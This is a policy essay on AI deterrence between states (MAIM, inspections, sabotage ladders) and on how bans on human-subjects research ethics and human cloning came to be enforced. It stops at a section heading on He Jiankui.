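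*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in reply to critics. A country with AI systems that could do AI research without human help might improve them so quickly that a small lead became overwhelming. It could then develop weapons that nobody else could resist. Its rivals would not trust a promise to use the technology peacefully, and they would also fear that it might lose control of its own system, so they would want to stop the project early. Hendrycks and Khoja think they could, because frontier AI depends on large, conspicuous data centres, a fragile supply of chips and companies with poor security. Each country would foresee this and hold back, or at least avoid the riskiest research.

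Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces this to a chain of probabilities, with the United States in the lead. He puts the chance that China would expect a superintelligent America to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is

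*0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.*

These estimates are one researcher's judgements. If each were ten percentage points higher, the answer would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%. Delaney also separates this forecast from whether governments should want MAIM. Someone who thinks AI developers need many more years to make their systems safe might accept a risk of war to gain that time, but someone who mainly fears nuclear war would not.

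The comparison with the Cold War is misleading about the role of first strikes. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear peace rested on the fact that neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. In Waltz's terms, MAIM is a threat of preventive war, an attack on a rival before it becomes too strong. Waltz thought such attacks on young nuclear programmes unlikely, because the attacker would have to keep repeating them or occupy the country.

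Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ, and they compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development. That comparison supports Waltz's objection, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran again within nine months.

### What would trigger an attack?

Hendrycks's main example of a red line, an act that would provoke sabotage, is running a large fleet of AI systems that do AI research without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI will take over research gradually, so a country could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. By the time automation was complete, its rivals might have very little time to respond. A general improvement in programming ability would also bring a model closer to the line, even if nobody had trained it for AI research.

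Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precisely defined threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could provoke a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no country has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

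They are right that a vague threat can deter. But the share of research that AI does inside a company is visible mainly to that company, whereas everyone would notice a national power cut. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably already under way, given how much engineering coding agents now do. If so, it began without any obvious moment for a rival to object.

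Detection may be an even bigger problem. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a better training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Arnold adds that spies who monitor a rival's AI can also steal it, so each side would try to keep them out. Development spread over many laboratories and sites would be even harder to monitor.

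Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage would persuade countries to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular because a government would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would need a believable threat to get the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, although that would be much closer to ordinary blackmail.

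### Could sabotage stay limited?

MAIM's supporters want countries to agree on a ladder of responses that starts with small acts of interference and allows time to negotiate before anything worse. Delaney adds that the early steps would show a country what its rival would not tolerate.

However, small attacks may be too weak to work. MIRI expects them only to delay an AI project, because developers can restore a saved copy of a model and replace damaged equipment. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and development slowed but never stopped. A delay might not deter a government that believed its survival depended on winning. Its rival would then have to threaten something much more destructive.

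Mazarr reports that he and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see a similar danger if AI projects become well protected against covert interference, because rivals could then threaten only missile strikes.

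Some of these critics would therefore rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to strike each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their data centres and preparing society for attacks that use AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. An earlier suggestion by Baum and colleagues (2022) is much closer to Cold War deterrence than MAIM is. As Hatz describes it, rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its AI infrastructure.

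The two approaches require opposite policies. MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable, and its supporters want them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Mazarr would hide some data centres and defend the rest. His plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven advances, so that no country suddenly gains the power to dominate the others. If he is wrong, well-protected data centres would give a country what it needed to seize that power. They would also be harder for an international inspector to find and count.

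### How inspection could strengthen deterrence

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a government, that a bid which its rival stops costs it 50, and that restraint on both sides is worth 40. If *q* is the chance that the rival stops the bid, the bid is worth

*100(1 − q) − 50q = 100 − 150q.*

The bid is worth more than the 40 from restraint only if *q*, the chance that the rival stops it, is below 0.4. To stop the bid, the rival must discover it and then act successfully. If spies have a 0.5 chance of discovering the bid and the chance of success after discovery is 0.7, *q* is 0.35 and the bid is the better choice. If inspections raise the chance of discovery to 0.8, *q* rises to 0.56 and the bid is worth only 16. Restraint is then the better choice, even though the rival has gained no new means of attack.

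The result depends on what the government stands to gain and lose.

| Situation | A bid pays if the chance of being stopped is below | Spies only (0.35) | With inspections (0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.40 | Bid | Restraint |
| Sabotage only causes delay, so a "stopped" bid is still worth 20 | 0.75 | Bid | Bid |
| Winning is worth 1,000 | 0.91 | Bid | Bid |
| Restraint is worth only 10, because the government expects the rival to cheat | 0.60 | Bid | Bid |
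| Restraint is worth 60, because the agreement also brings trade or technology | 0.27 | Restraint | Restraint |

Better inspections alone cannot make the government hold back in the cases where sabotage only causes delay or winning is worth 1,000. Even if inspectors discovered every bid, the rival would stop only 70% of them. Making restraint more attractive can deter a bid as well as a threat can, and it carries no risk of war. In the last row, the government holds back even if its rival has only spies and no inspectors.

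The numbers may differ between the two countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause, and finds that their relative positions matter. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the country behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

Inspections can also prevent an attack or a rushed deployment by showing that nothing threatening is happening. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a leader that knows its rival cannot deploy human-level AI for a long time has no need to hurry and can prioritize safety. But the inspectors' reports might help an attacker choose its targets, a complaint Iran has made about the IAEA.

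A country that discovers cheating can respond by resuming its own AI development instead of resorting to sabotage, as in the model of a pause between two AI powers in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). A threat to resume development is easier to believe than a threat of a missile strike, but it works only if the country discovers the cheating early enough to catch up or stay ahead.

Inspectors have less time to find a violation as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After two years of pause it needs only 5.7 months, even though neither country has openly trained a better model. Finding violations sooner makes monitoring more expensive. The pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or after about 32 months if monitoring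 costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worthwhile. These cutoffs rest on invented national payoffs and an assumption that computing power doubles every six months, so they are not forecasts.

Inspections do not solve the problem of trust that Ukraine and Libya illustrate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) formally models a state that is close to a decisive lead and wants to convince its rival that it would not abuse that lead, so that the rival does not attack first. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself to such restraint, because other countries could not hold it to its promise once it was dominant. He suggests that the United States could build AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to remove this safeguard, but he thinks it may not want to limit itself so much.

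Hendrycks and Khoja say that a basic form of MAIM would need no treaty but that more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. Delaney likewise thinks that MAIM's long-term stability depends on verification. So even on its supporters' account, deterrence would work better with much of what a global AI regulator would provide. Deterrence could also help such a regulator, which would otherwise have trouble punishing a superpower.

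### Harm that nobody chose

A threat can deter only someone who is making a decision and has something to lose. If a company's AI system damages a hospital network because of an unnoticed error, no government chose that outcome, so a rival's threat could not have prevented it.

Small groups are difficult to deter for other reasons. Terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen might have no data centre to attack, and the authorities might never learn who they were. The paper that proposed MAIM recognises this and proposes separate controls to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from such groups. But MAIM could also make the problem worse. Delaney says its supporters might favour policies such as not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, since rivals need to be able to see and disrupt each other's projects. Criminals might exploit the same weaknesses to steal a model.

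Loss of control is the hardest case for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues treat it as a separate danger from defeat or war, because a country could win the race and still lose control of its own system. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence would help, because they think developers are most likely to lose control during fully automated research, which rivals would threaten to sabotage. That benefit is real, but it covers only projects that cross the red line and that rivals notice. A government could stay below the line and still lose control of a system it believed was safe.

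American bombers carried nuclear weapons over Thule to make deterrence more reliable. Civilian officials ended the flights in 1968, after a series of crashes, but the air force still planned to resume them in a future crisis. So even with deterrence, someone would still have to test AI models, investigate accidents and order companies to stop unsafe work.

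## How rules for research on human subjects became binding

Ethics review boards work without an international inspectorate, and several of the documents they rely on began as nonbinding statements of principle. Over about half a century, those principles gained force as governments withheld funding from researchers who ignored them, drug regulators kept those researchers' products off the market, and journals refused to publish their work.

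### From Nuremberg to Good Clinical Practice

In August 1947 an American military court at Nuremberg convicted 15 German doctors of war crimes and crimes against humanity for experimenting on people without their consent. It sentenced seven of them to death. The judgment included ten rules for experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Others let the subject end the experiment and require the scientist to stop it if injury or death becomes likely.

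*The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) argues that the judges meant the Code to cover ordinary medical research as well as Nazi crimes. But nobody had the job of enforcing it after the trial, and many American doctors assumed it did not apply to them.

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted its own rules, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964. They were weaker on consent than the Code, requiring a doctor who combined research with treatment to get the patient's consent only "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". In later revisions, the association dropped that wording, called for independent committees to review each study, and told journals not to publish research that broke the rules. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), the latest revision, from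 October 2024, gives ethics committees the authority to suspend ongoing research and calls for review in both countries when a team from one works in the other.

Neither document helped the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study. The US Public Health Service began the study in Alabama in 1932 to record how the disease develops, and enrolled hundreds of Black men. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, recounts that penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943. The researchers did not offer it to the men who had syphilis. The study ended only after the Associated Press exposed it in 1972, 25 years after American judges wrote the Nuremberg Code.

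Congress responded in 1974 with the National Research Act, which required any institution seeking a health department grant for research on people to set up an ethics review board. The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles. Respect for persons is the basis for informed consent. Beneficence means weighing a study's risks against its benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks of research and who benefits from it, and at Tuskegee these were different people.

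In 1991 the health department and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared set of regulations based on these ideas. It covers research that federal agencies support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A board must approve the study, and the researchers must get informed consent. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the research could not practicably be done without the waiver.

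Drug companies mostly follow a different document, Good Clinical Practice, which is a detailed standard for running and recording trials. Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan wrote it in the 1990s. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which maintains it, adopted the latest version in January 2025. That version took effect in the European Union in July, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it as guidance in September. GaBI Online's *ICH adopts Good Clinical Practice Guideline for clinical trials* (2025) describes the standard's purpose as helping regulators accept trial data from one another's countries. Companies have a commercial reason to comply, because they can use the same trial to apply for approval in several markets.

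By 2009, at least 84 countries required informed consent by law, according to *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc* (2009), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The court also cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that has banned experiments without free consent since 1976 and binds more than 160 states. But the covenant has no inspectors to visit hospitals, so enforcement depends almost entirely on national institutions.

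### One trial and four gates

An imaginary American company wants to test a malaria drug on 600 adults in Ghana. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) will pay part of the cost, and the company hopes to sell the drug in America and Europe.

Ethics boards in both countries read the plan first. They look at the risks, how the researchers will choose participants and what participants will learn about the study, and they can demand changes or refuse approval. The Ghanaian authorities also take part in the decision. According to the head of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, a sponsor in an African country needs written authorisation from the medicines regulator, approval from the national ethics committee and explicit clearance from the government (CIDRAP's *CDC-funded hep B vaccine study in Africa suspended pending review, officials say*).

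Funders can also enforce the rules. NIH can withdraw its grant if researchers break them, and a government can use its grants to influence work it does not pay for. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes an American policy of July 2026 on experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. Institutions that break the policy can lose federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy also requires institutions to monitor some of the research they pay for with other money.

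The company then needs approval from the drug regulator, and the FDA accepts foreign data only from trials with informed consent. If ignoring consent would save the company $1 million and losing American approval would cost it $500 million, even a 1% chance of being caught means an expected loss of $5 million. A regulator with few inspectors can therefore deter a company that needs its approval badly enough. This deterrent does not protect people in trials the company never plans to submit to a regulator.

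The last check comes at publication, when a journal editor who follows the Declaration of Helsinki should reject a paper on an unethical trial. Rejection matters a great deal to a university scientist whose career depends on publishing, but less to a company that mainly wants to sell a drug.

Only the review boards and the Ghanaian authorities have to act before anyone takes the drug. The regulator and the journal usually judge the trial after it has finished, which is too late to prevent harm, though they can still punish a breach.

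### Kano and Guinea-Bissau

During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, Pfizer tested the antibiotic Trovan on sick children at a hospital in Kano, northern Nigeria. According to the families who later sued, 100 children received Trovan and 100 received an established drug, and five children in the first group and six in the second died. The families alleged that Pfizer never told them about the experiment, or that Médecins Sans Frontières was offering a proven treatment free at the same site. They also alleged that Pfizer gave the comparison group too low a dose. Pfizer has always maintained that meningitis caused the deaths and injuries. The cases were settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

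Pfizer had a letter of approval from the hospital's ethics committee. The families alleged that Nigerian officials wrote the letter well after the trial and backdated it, and that the hospital had no ethics committee on the letter's date. If so, the trial went ahead without the ethics review that was supposed to be the first check on it, and an American official reading the file would have had trouble detecting this.

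The penalties came late. Kano's state government sued in 2007 for $2.75 billion, according to JURIST's *Pfizer finalizes settlement with Nigeria state in drug testing lawsuit* (2009). It settled two years later for $75 million, less than 3% of what it had sought. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pfizer Settles Drug Testing Case With Nigerian State for $75 Million* gives the breakdown as $35 million for people in the trial, $30 million for health care in Kano and $10 million for the state's legal costs. The families who had sued in America settled in 2011. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic reported that families could receive at most $175,000 for a child who had died or been permanently disabled.

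The appeals court cited reports that distrust of the Trovan experiment had contributed to an 11-month local boycott of polio vaccination. Between 2003 and 2006, polio spread from Nigeria to 20 countries that had been free of it.

A more recent trial met more resistance. In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) awarded $1.6 million to a Danish university team to study hepatitis B vaccination in 14,000 newborns in Guinea-Bissau. Half would get the vaccine at birth and half at six weeks. The World Health Organization recommends a dose within 24 hours of birth, because mothers can infect their babies during delivery, and nearly one in five adults in Guinea-Bissau carries the virus. The researchers, from the Bandim Health Project, replied in *A Statement on Ethical Questions Raised* that no child would receive less than standard care. Guinea-Bissau was not due to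 give all newborns the birth dose until 2027.

The funder did not serve as a check on this trial. The Associated Press's *US awards no-bid contract to Denmark scientists studying hepatitis B vaccine* reported that the award had skipped the usual ethics review and that health department officials had told the CDC to approve it. Accounts of the ethics review in Guinea-Bissau conflict. The researchers said the national ethics committee had approved the trial. The health minister said the committee's six members had not met to review it, according to The Independent's *Guinea-Bissau suspends Trump-backed hepatitis B vaccine study for ethical review*. According to NPR's *A vaccine trial is called 'unethical' and a 'unique' opportunity* (2026), he said a local committee had approved it without the necessary technical resources.

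The government suspended the trial in January 2026 and cancelled it in November. It also banned vaccine trials involving children, and police seized vaccines from the research centre. Africanews' *La Guinée-Bissau renonce à un essai clinique dangereux pour les nourrissons* (2026) reports that the university's ethics committee in Denmark had voted for the study on 30 September, and that six of its 15 members resigned in protest. A guest post on Retraction Watch (2026) had cited the rule that journals should refuse such work.

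The host government stopped a trial backed by a rich country's health department, which is much better than what happened in Kano. But it acted after an international outcry, and the trial had already passed its formal reviews, so a study with less publicity might have gone ahead.

### The Facebook experiment

A Facebook experiment exposed a different gap in the rules. In 2012, in a study of about 690,000 users, the company showed some people fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. People who saw fewer negative posts used very slightly more positive words. The results caused an outcry when PNAS published them in 2014. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts that critics objected that users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service, and that no outsider had properly reviewed the ethics.

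Facebook had not broken the Common Rule, since a private company had no obligation to follow it, as the journal's editors noted in a statement that Retraction Watch reproduced. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, had decided that its board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself. Private companies do need ethics review when they test drugs on people for FDA approval, so the gap covers research with neither public money nor a product that needs approval. Fiske and Hauser, in *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, point out that internet companies experiment all the time, and that users' only protection is agreements they typically don't read.

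Facebook could have avoided the dispute by keeping its results private. Rules that apply only to those who publish therefore give others a reason not to. Michelle Meyer, a specialist in research ethics, saw this danger when Facebook announced new internal rules later that year, and she was pleased that the company would still publish at least some of its research despite the backlash (Meyer, 2014).

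### Do review boards protect people?

Nobody has good measurements of whether review boards keep research participants safe. The United States has about 2,300 boards. GAO found that the FDA carried out an average of 133 board inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, while the health department's own office aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At its average rate, the FDA would need about 17 years to inspect every board, even if it never visited the same one twice. Neither agency had assessed whether the boards' reviews protect participants, partly because no accepted measure exists.

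GAO also tested independent boards, which have no tie to the institution doing the research. It sent three of them a plan for testing an invented medical device on people. One board approved the plan, and later closed after GAO published the result in 2009. Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are, but the share of research on experimental drugs that independent boards reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Some policymakers worry that boards run for profit have a reason to approve research quickly.

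The academic research is no more conclusive. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review. None was a controlled trial, and only seven studied the people who take part in research. Most dealt with administration, such as how long approval takes. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined those terms precisely. *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (Coleman and Bouësseau, 2008) makes a similar criticism of audits, which mostly check a committee's structure and procedures. *The Structure and Function of Research Ethics Committees in Africa* (Kass, Hyder and colleagues, 2007) reports that committees often disagree with each other, and cites an American study that raised "serious concerns" about 14% of reviews.

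The best case for review boards comes from a 1996 report in which the GAO judged that federal oversight and the boards' visible work had made serious abuse less likely, though it acknowledged that little data measured the effect directly. If this were one person's guess, I would call it plausible at most, but there is a reason behind it.

Researchers who know that a review board will read their plans may never propose a dangerous study, and counts of rejected plans would miss this effect. But lawsuits, newspapers and stronger ideas about patients' rights could also have deterred such studies. Universities could learn more by sending a study plan with known flaws to a few hundred boards and counting how many notice the flaws.

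### Which gates would an AI company meet?

A frontier AI company that pays for its own research does not need a grant, and it can announce its results on its own website. The Common Rule was not written for such companies either. Training a model on anonymous text is not research on human subjects under the rule's definition, and the Congressional Research Service lists the use of people's identifiable data to develop AI as an open question for policymakers. Organisations other than research funders and journals would therefore have to set the conditions that AI companies must meet.

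| Gate in medicine | What it can withhold | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review board | Permission to start | Independent testing before release | Testers often cannot stop a release |
| Public funder | Grants | Government contracts | The company may not need them |
| Drug regulator | The right to sell | Rules on market access | The company can use a model without selling it |
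| Journal | Publication | None of much importance | The company can publish its own work |
| Hospital that hosts a trial | Staff and premises | Cloud provider | The largest developers can build their own data centres |
| Trial insurer | Cover for injuries | Liability insurer | The company may go without cover |

Market access gave medical rules most of their power over companies, and AI companies also want to sell in rich countries. The European Union has made the most use of this leverage. Since August 2025, it has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and those that train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce serious risks. Unlike drug companies, however, developers do not have to wait for approval of each product. Governments can also loosen such rules. In December 2025, the US health department proposed to stop requiring a "model card", which describes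 how an AI tool works, for certified health software. The law firm Fenwick (2026) expected a final rule in August 2026 and advised hospitals to consider strengthening their own controls.

Requiring approval before sale also comes too late to prevent some of the dangers of AI. A company can use an unreleased model internally to write code or do research, and a thief can copy it, whereas an unapproved drug in a company's freezer cannot hurt a patient.

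Governments can use their purchasing to impose conditions on companies without a new law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards for truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". An agency could also require a safety test in its contracts. But the government in office chooses the conditions, and the next one can replace them. A company that earns 2% of its revenue from government contracts will also give up those contracts rather than accept a rule that costs it 5%.

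Insurers have a reason to act as inspectors, since they lose money when their customers cause harm, but so far some have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Such exclusions would make AI companies more careful only if their customers or the law required them to be insured, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe in any case.

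Cloud providers can act much faster. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after a newspaper investigation into the use of its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A provider could likewise refuse to host a training run that lacked an outside safety review. But several big cloud companies build frontier models or have invested in firms that do, so they would be judging their own products or a partner's.

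Independent testing before release is the closest thing AI has to an ethics review board. In 2025 American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's systems and found security flaws, which the company then fixed. OpenAI had agreed to these tests, and the testers had no power to delay a release. Giving them that power would require a law, or a large customer that refused to buy untested models. Governments could use GAO's method to check any testers, by submitting a model with a hidden dangerous ability to see which testers find it.

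### How long it took

The history of research ethics is encouraging for people who want AI rules but doubt that governments will agree on a treaty with inspectors. Consent became a near-global legal requirement because countries copied it into their own laws, and because the United States would not approve drugs tested without it. A few large markets could spread a safety standard for AI in a similar way, even to companies in countries that never formally accepted it.

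The slow pace of this history is discouraging. Seventeen years passed between the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, and ten more before Congress required review boards. The count of 84 countries came 62 years after the Nuremberg Code. Reform usually followed a scandal, after people had already been harmed. The rules also tended to address only the most recent abuse, so boards designed for publicly funded research had no authority over Facebook.

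Waiting for scandals is more defensible for some AI risks than for others. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the victims are identifiable and a regulator can tighten the rules before many more people are harmed. If a company loses control of a very capable system, there may be no chance to learn from the mistake.

Still, a small disaster can produce a rule that prevents a larger one. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used that law to hold up the sedative thalidomide because she was not satisfied with the evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few were American.

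## How the bans on human cloning and embryo editing have fared

Ethics review boards decide how studies on people may go ahead, but many countries ban two kinds of experiment outright. The first is reproductive cloning, which would make a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person. The second is heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Some of these countries still let scientists clone or edit embryos in the laboratory, as long as nobody uses one to start a pregnancy.

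Campaigners for a halt to frontier AI cite the bans on human cloning and embryo editing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. The letter listed human cloning and heritable editing among the technologies that society had already paused. Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned child, and only three children with edited genomes are known.

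### Agreement on the ban but not on the treaty

Scientists in Scotland produced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, in 1996. They took the nucleus out of an egg, replaced it with the nucleus of a cell from an adult ewe's udder, and implanted the embryo in another sheep. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 such eggs. In principle the same method could produce a human baby. A laboratory could also grow the embryo for only a few days and then take its stem cells, which might grow into tissue that matched a patient. Scientists call this research cloning or therapeutic cloning. People who believe that human life begins at fertilisation object that this research creates a human being in order to destroy it.

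In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to negotiate a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Four years of argument followed. Langlois (2017) attributes this to the dispute over research cloning in *The global governance of human cloning*. By late 2003 the Assembly's legal committee had two drafts. Costa Rica and its allies wanted to ban all human cloning, while Belgium and its allies wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to ban, suspend or regulate other human cloning.

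Each side preferred no treaty to the other side's treaty. Supporters of a total ban feared that a narrower one would imply approval of research cloning, and countries that wanted the research could not accept a total ban. Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the question for two years. The committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, India's delegate said that all states wanted to ban reproductive cloning but could not agree how.

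Nigel Cameron, who had advised the American delegation and wanted a total ban, thought the motion came from people who expected to lose a vote on the ban. He counted 64 countries as co-sponsors of the total ban and 40 more as supporters. Together they would have been a majority of the UN's 191 members, but a majority vote could not have made Britain or China join the treaty.

The Assembly returned to the question after one year and settled for a declaration, which it adopted in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on states to prohibit human cloning insofar as it was "incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Governments could read this as a total ban or as permitting cloning for research. Germany and France had started the process together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. Norway, which banned both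 kinds of cloning at home, voted against it because the text lacked consensus. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Britain, China and South Korea said their policies would not change.

An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Suppose nearly every government would agree to forbid AI systems that help people make pathogens, but some insist that the same treaty also restrict all open-weight models. Countries that depend on open models would reject the treaty, and the widely supported ban would fail with it.

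### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

UNESCO took up the question in 2008. It has two bioethics committees of 36 members each, one of independent experts and the other of government representatives. A working group of the experts first recommended a binding ban. Many delegates expected a repeat of the fight in New York, so in 2009 the group recommended more dialogue, and in 2010 it returned to recommending a convention or a moratorium. Langlois, who sat in on the meetings in 2010 and 2011, reports that the American delegation was perplexed to see the idea return. Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. One of the experts asked them why a convention was premature in 2010 if it had been timely in 2001.

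In 2011 the experts discussed cloning in public for little more than an hour and did not adopt a final statement. Some wanted a vote, but the chair opposed one because the committee had always worked by consensus, which in effect gave every member a veto. The government representatives then dropped the matter. In 2015 the experts again called for a binding ban and the government representatives welcomed their report, but by 2017 UNESCO had not started drafting a treaty.

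Langlois blames the failure to agree more on the procedure than on the subject. She suggests workshops, shared examples of national laws, voluntary pledges like those in the Paris climate agreement, and a looser definition of consensus. These might well help a country that has no law on cloning and wants a model to copy. They would do less to settle the disagreement over the status of the embryo, which the outgoing chair thought would always prevent agreement.

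The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, does have a binding treaty against cloning human beings. This protocol took effect in 2001, and 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it when Langlois wrote. Turkey has since ratified it too, bringing the total to 24 by November 2025, according to the Council's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). The Council now has 46 members, because it expelled Russia in 2022.

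Germany and Britain have never signed the protocol, and France has signed but not ratified it, though all three ban reproductive cloning at home. A state can ratify the protocol only if it also ratifies a broader convention on biomedicine. The excerpts in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998* include that convention's ban on creating embryos for research, which Britain allows. The number of ratifications is therefore a poor guide to how many European countries would allow reproductive cloning.

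### Why has nobody cloned a child?

Some people say they have tried to clone humans. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl. It never produced the child or a DNA test. The fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos later said he had implanted cloned embryos in several women, but he reported no births.

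National bans may be one reason for the lack of cloned children. But Congress has never passed a law against reproductive cloning, and nobody has verified a cloned birth either in the states that forbid it or in those that do not, so statutes cannot be the whole explanation. This evidence is imperfect, because the FDA has claimed since 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission.

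Cloning is also dangerous and usually fails. In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly. Using nuclei from fetal cells, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got six pregnancies and two healthy babies. Using nuclei from adult cells, they implanted 181 embryos in 42 surrogates and got 22 pregnancies but only two live births, and both babies soon died. Copying a living adult would require adult cells, so the most relevant success rate was zero. Langlois notes that even most people who favour human cloning in principle agree that it would be unethical at such failure rates.

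However, the high failure rate that is supposed to explain why scientists have held back from cloning humans is partly a result of their holding back. South Korean scientists cloned the first dog in 2005 by implanting 1,095 embryos in 123 surrogates, and one puppy survived. Scientists kept practising, and companies now clone pets for about $50,000 each, but no hospital would let a doctor practise on women in this way.

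Pet cloning also shows that some people will pay a lot to copy an individual they love. Demand for cloned children is probably much weaker, since infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm. But nobody has good figures, partly because no reputable clinic offers the service.

Fear of professional disgrace is the hardest explanation to test. The scientists best able to clone a person have jobs, grants and colleagues to lose, and most of the people who announced plans to do it worked outside universities. That fits the explanation, but people outside universities may just be more willing to seek publicity.

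The absence of cloned children fits all of these explanations, so it cannot show which of them matters most. Other evidence could.

| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| National bans | Attempts concentrated where cloning is legal | No verified births in either kind of place |
| Danger and failure | Attempts begin once cloning is reliable in monkeys | Cloning monkeys is still unreliable |
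| Professional disgrace | Skilled scientists turn down well-paid offers, and say why | Anecdotes |
| Little demand | Few enquiries even where a clinic could legally offer it | Demand for cloned pets, but no good data on children |

Danger is the best-supported explanation for why nobody has cloned a child. The monkey results would deter a responsible doctor even without a law, and a reckless one would probably fail. But danger is also the explanation most likely to stop being true. In 2024 a team that included some of the same scientists reported a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years, the only survivor of 113 cloned embryos. If the success rate keeps rising and still nobody clones a child, the case that law and disgrace prevent it will be much stronger than it is today.

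### He Jiankui and the edited twins

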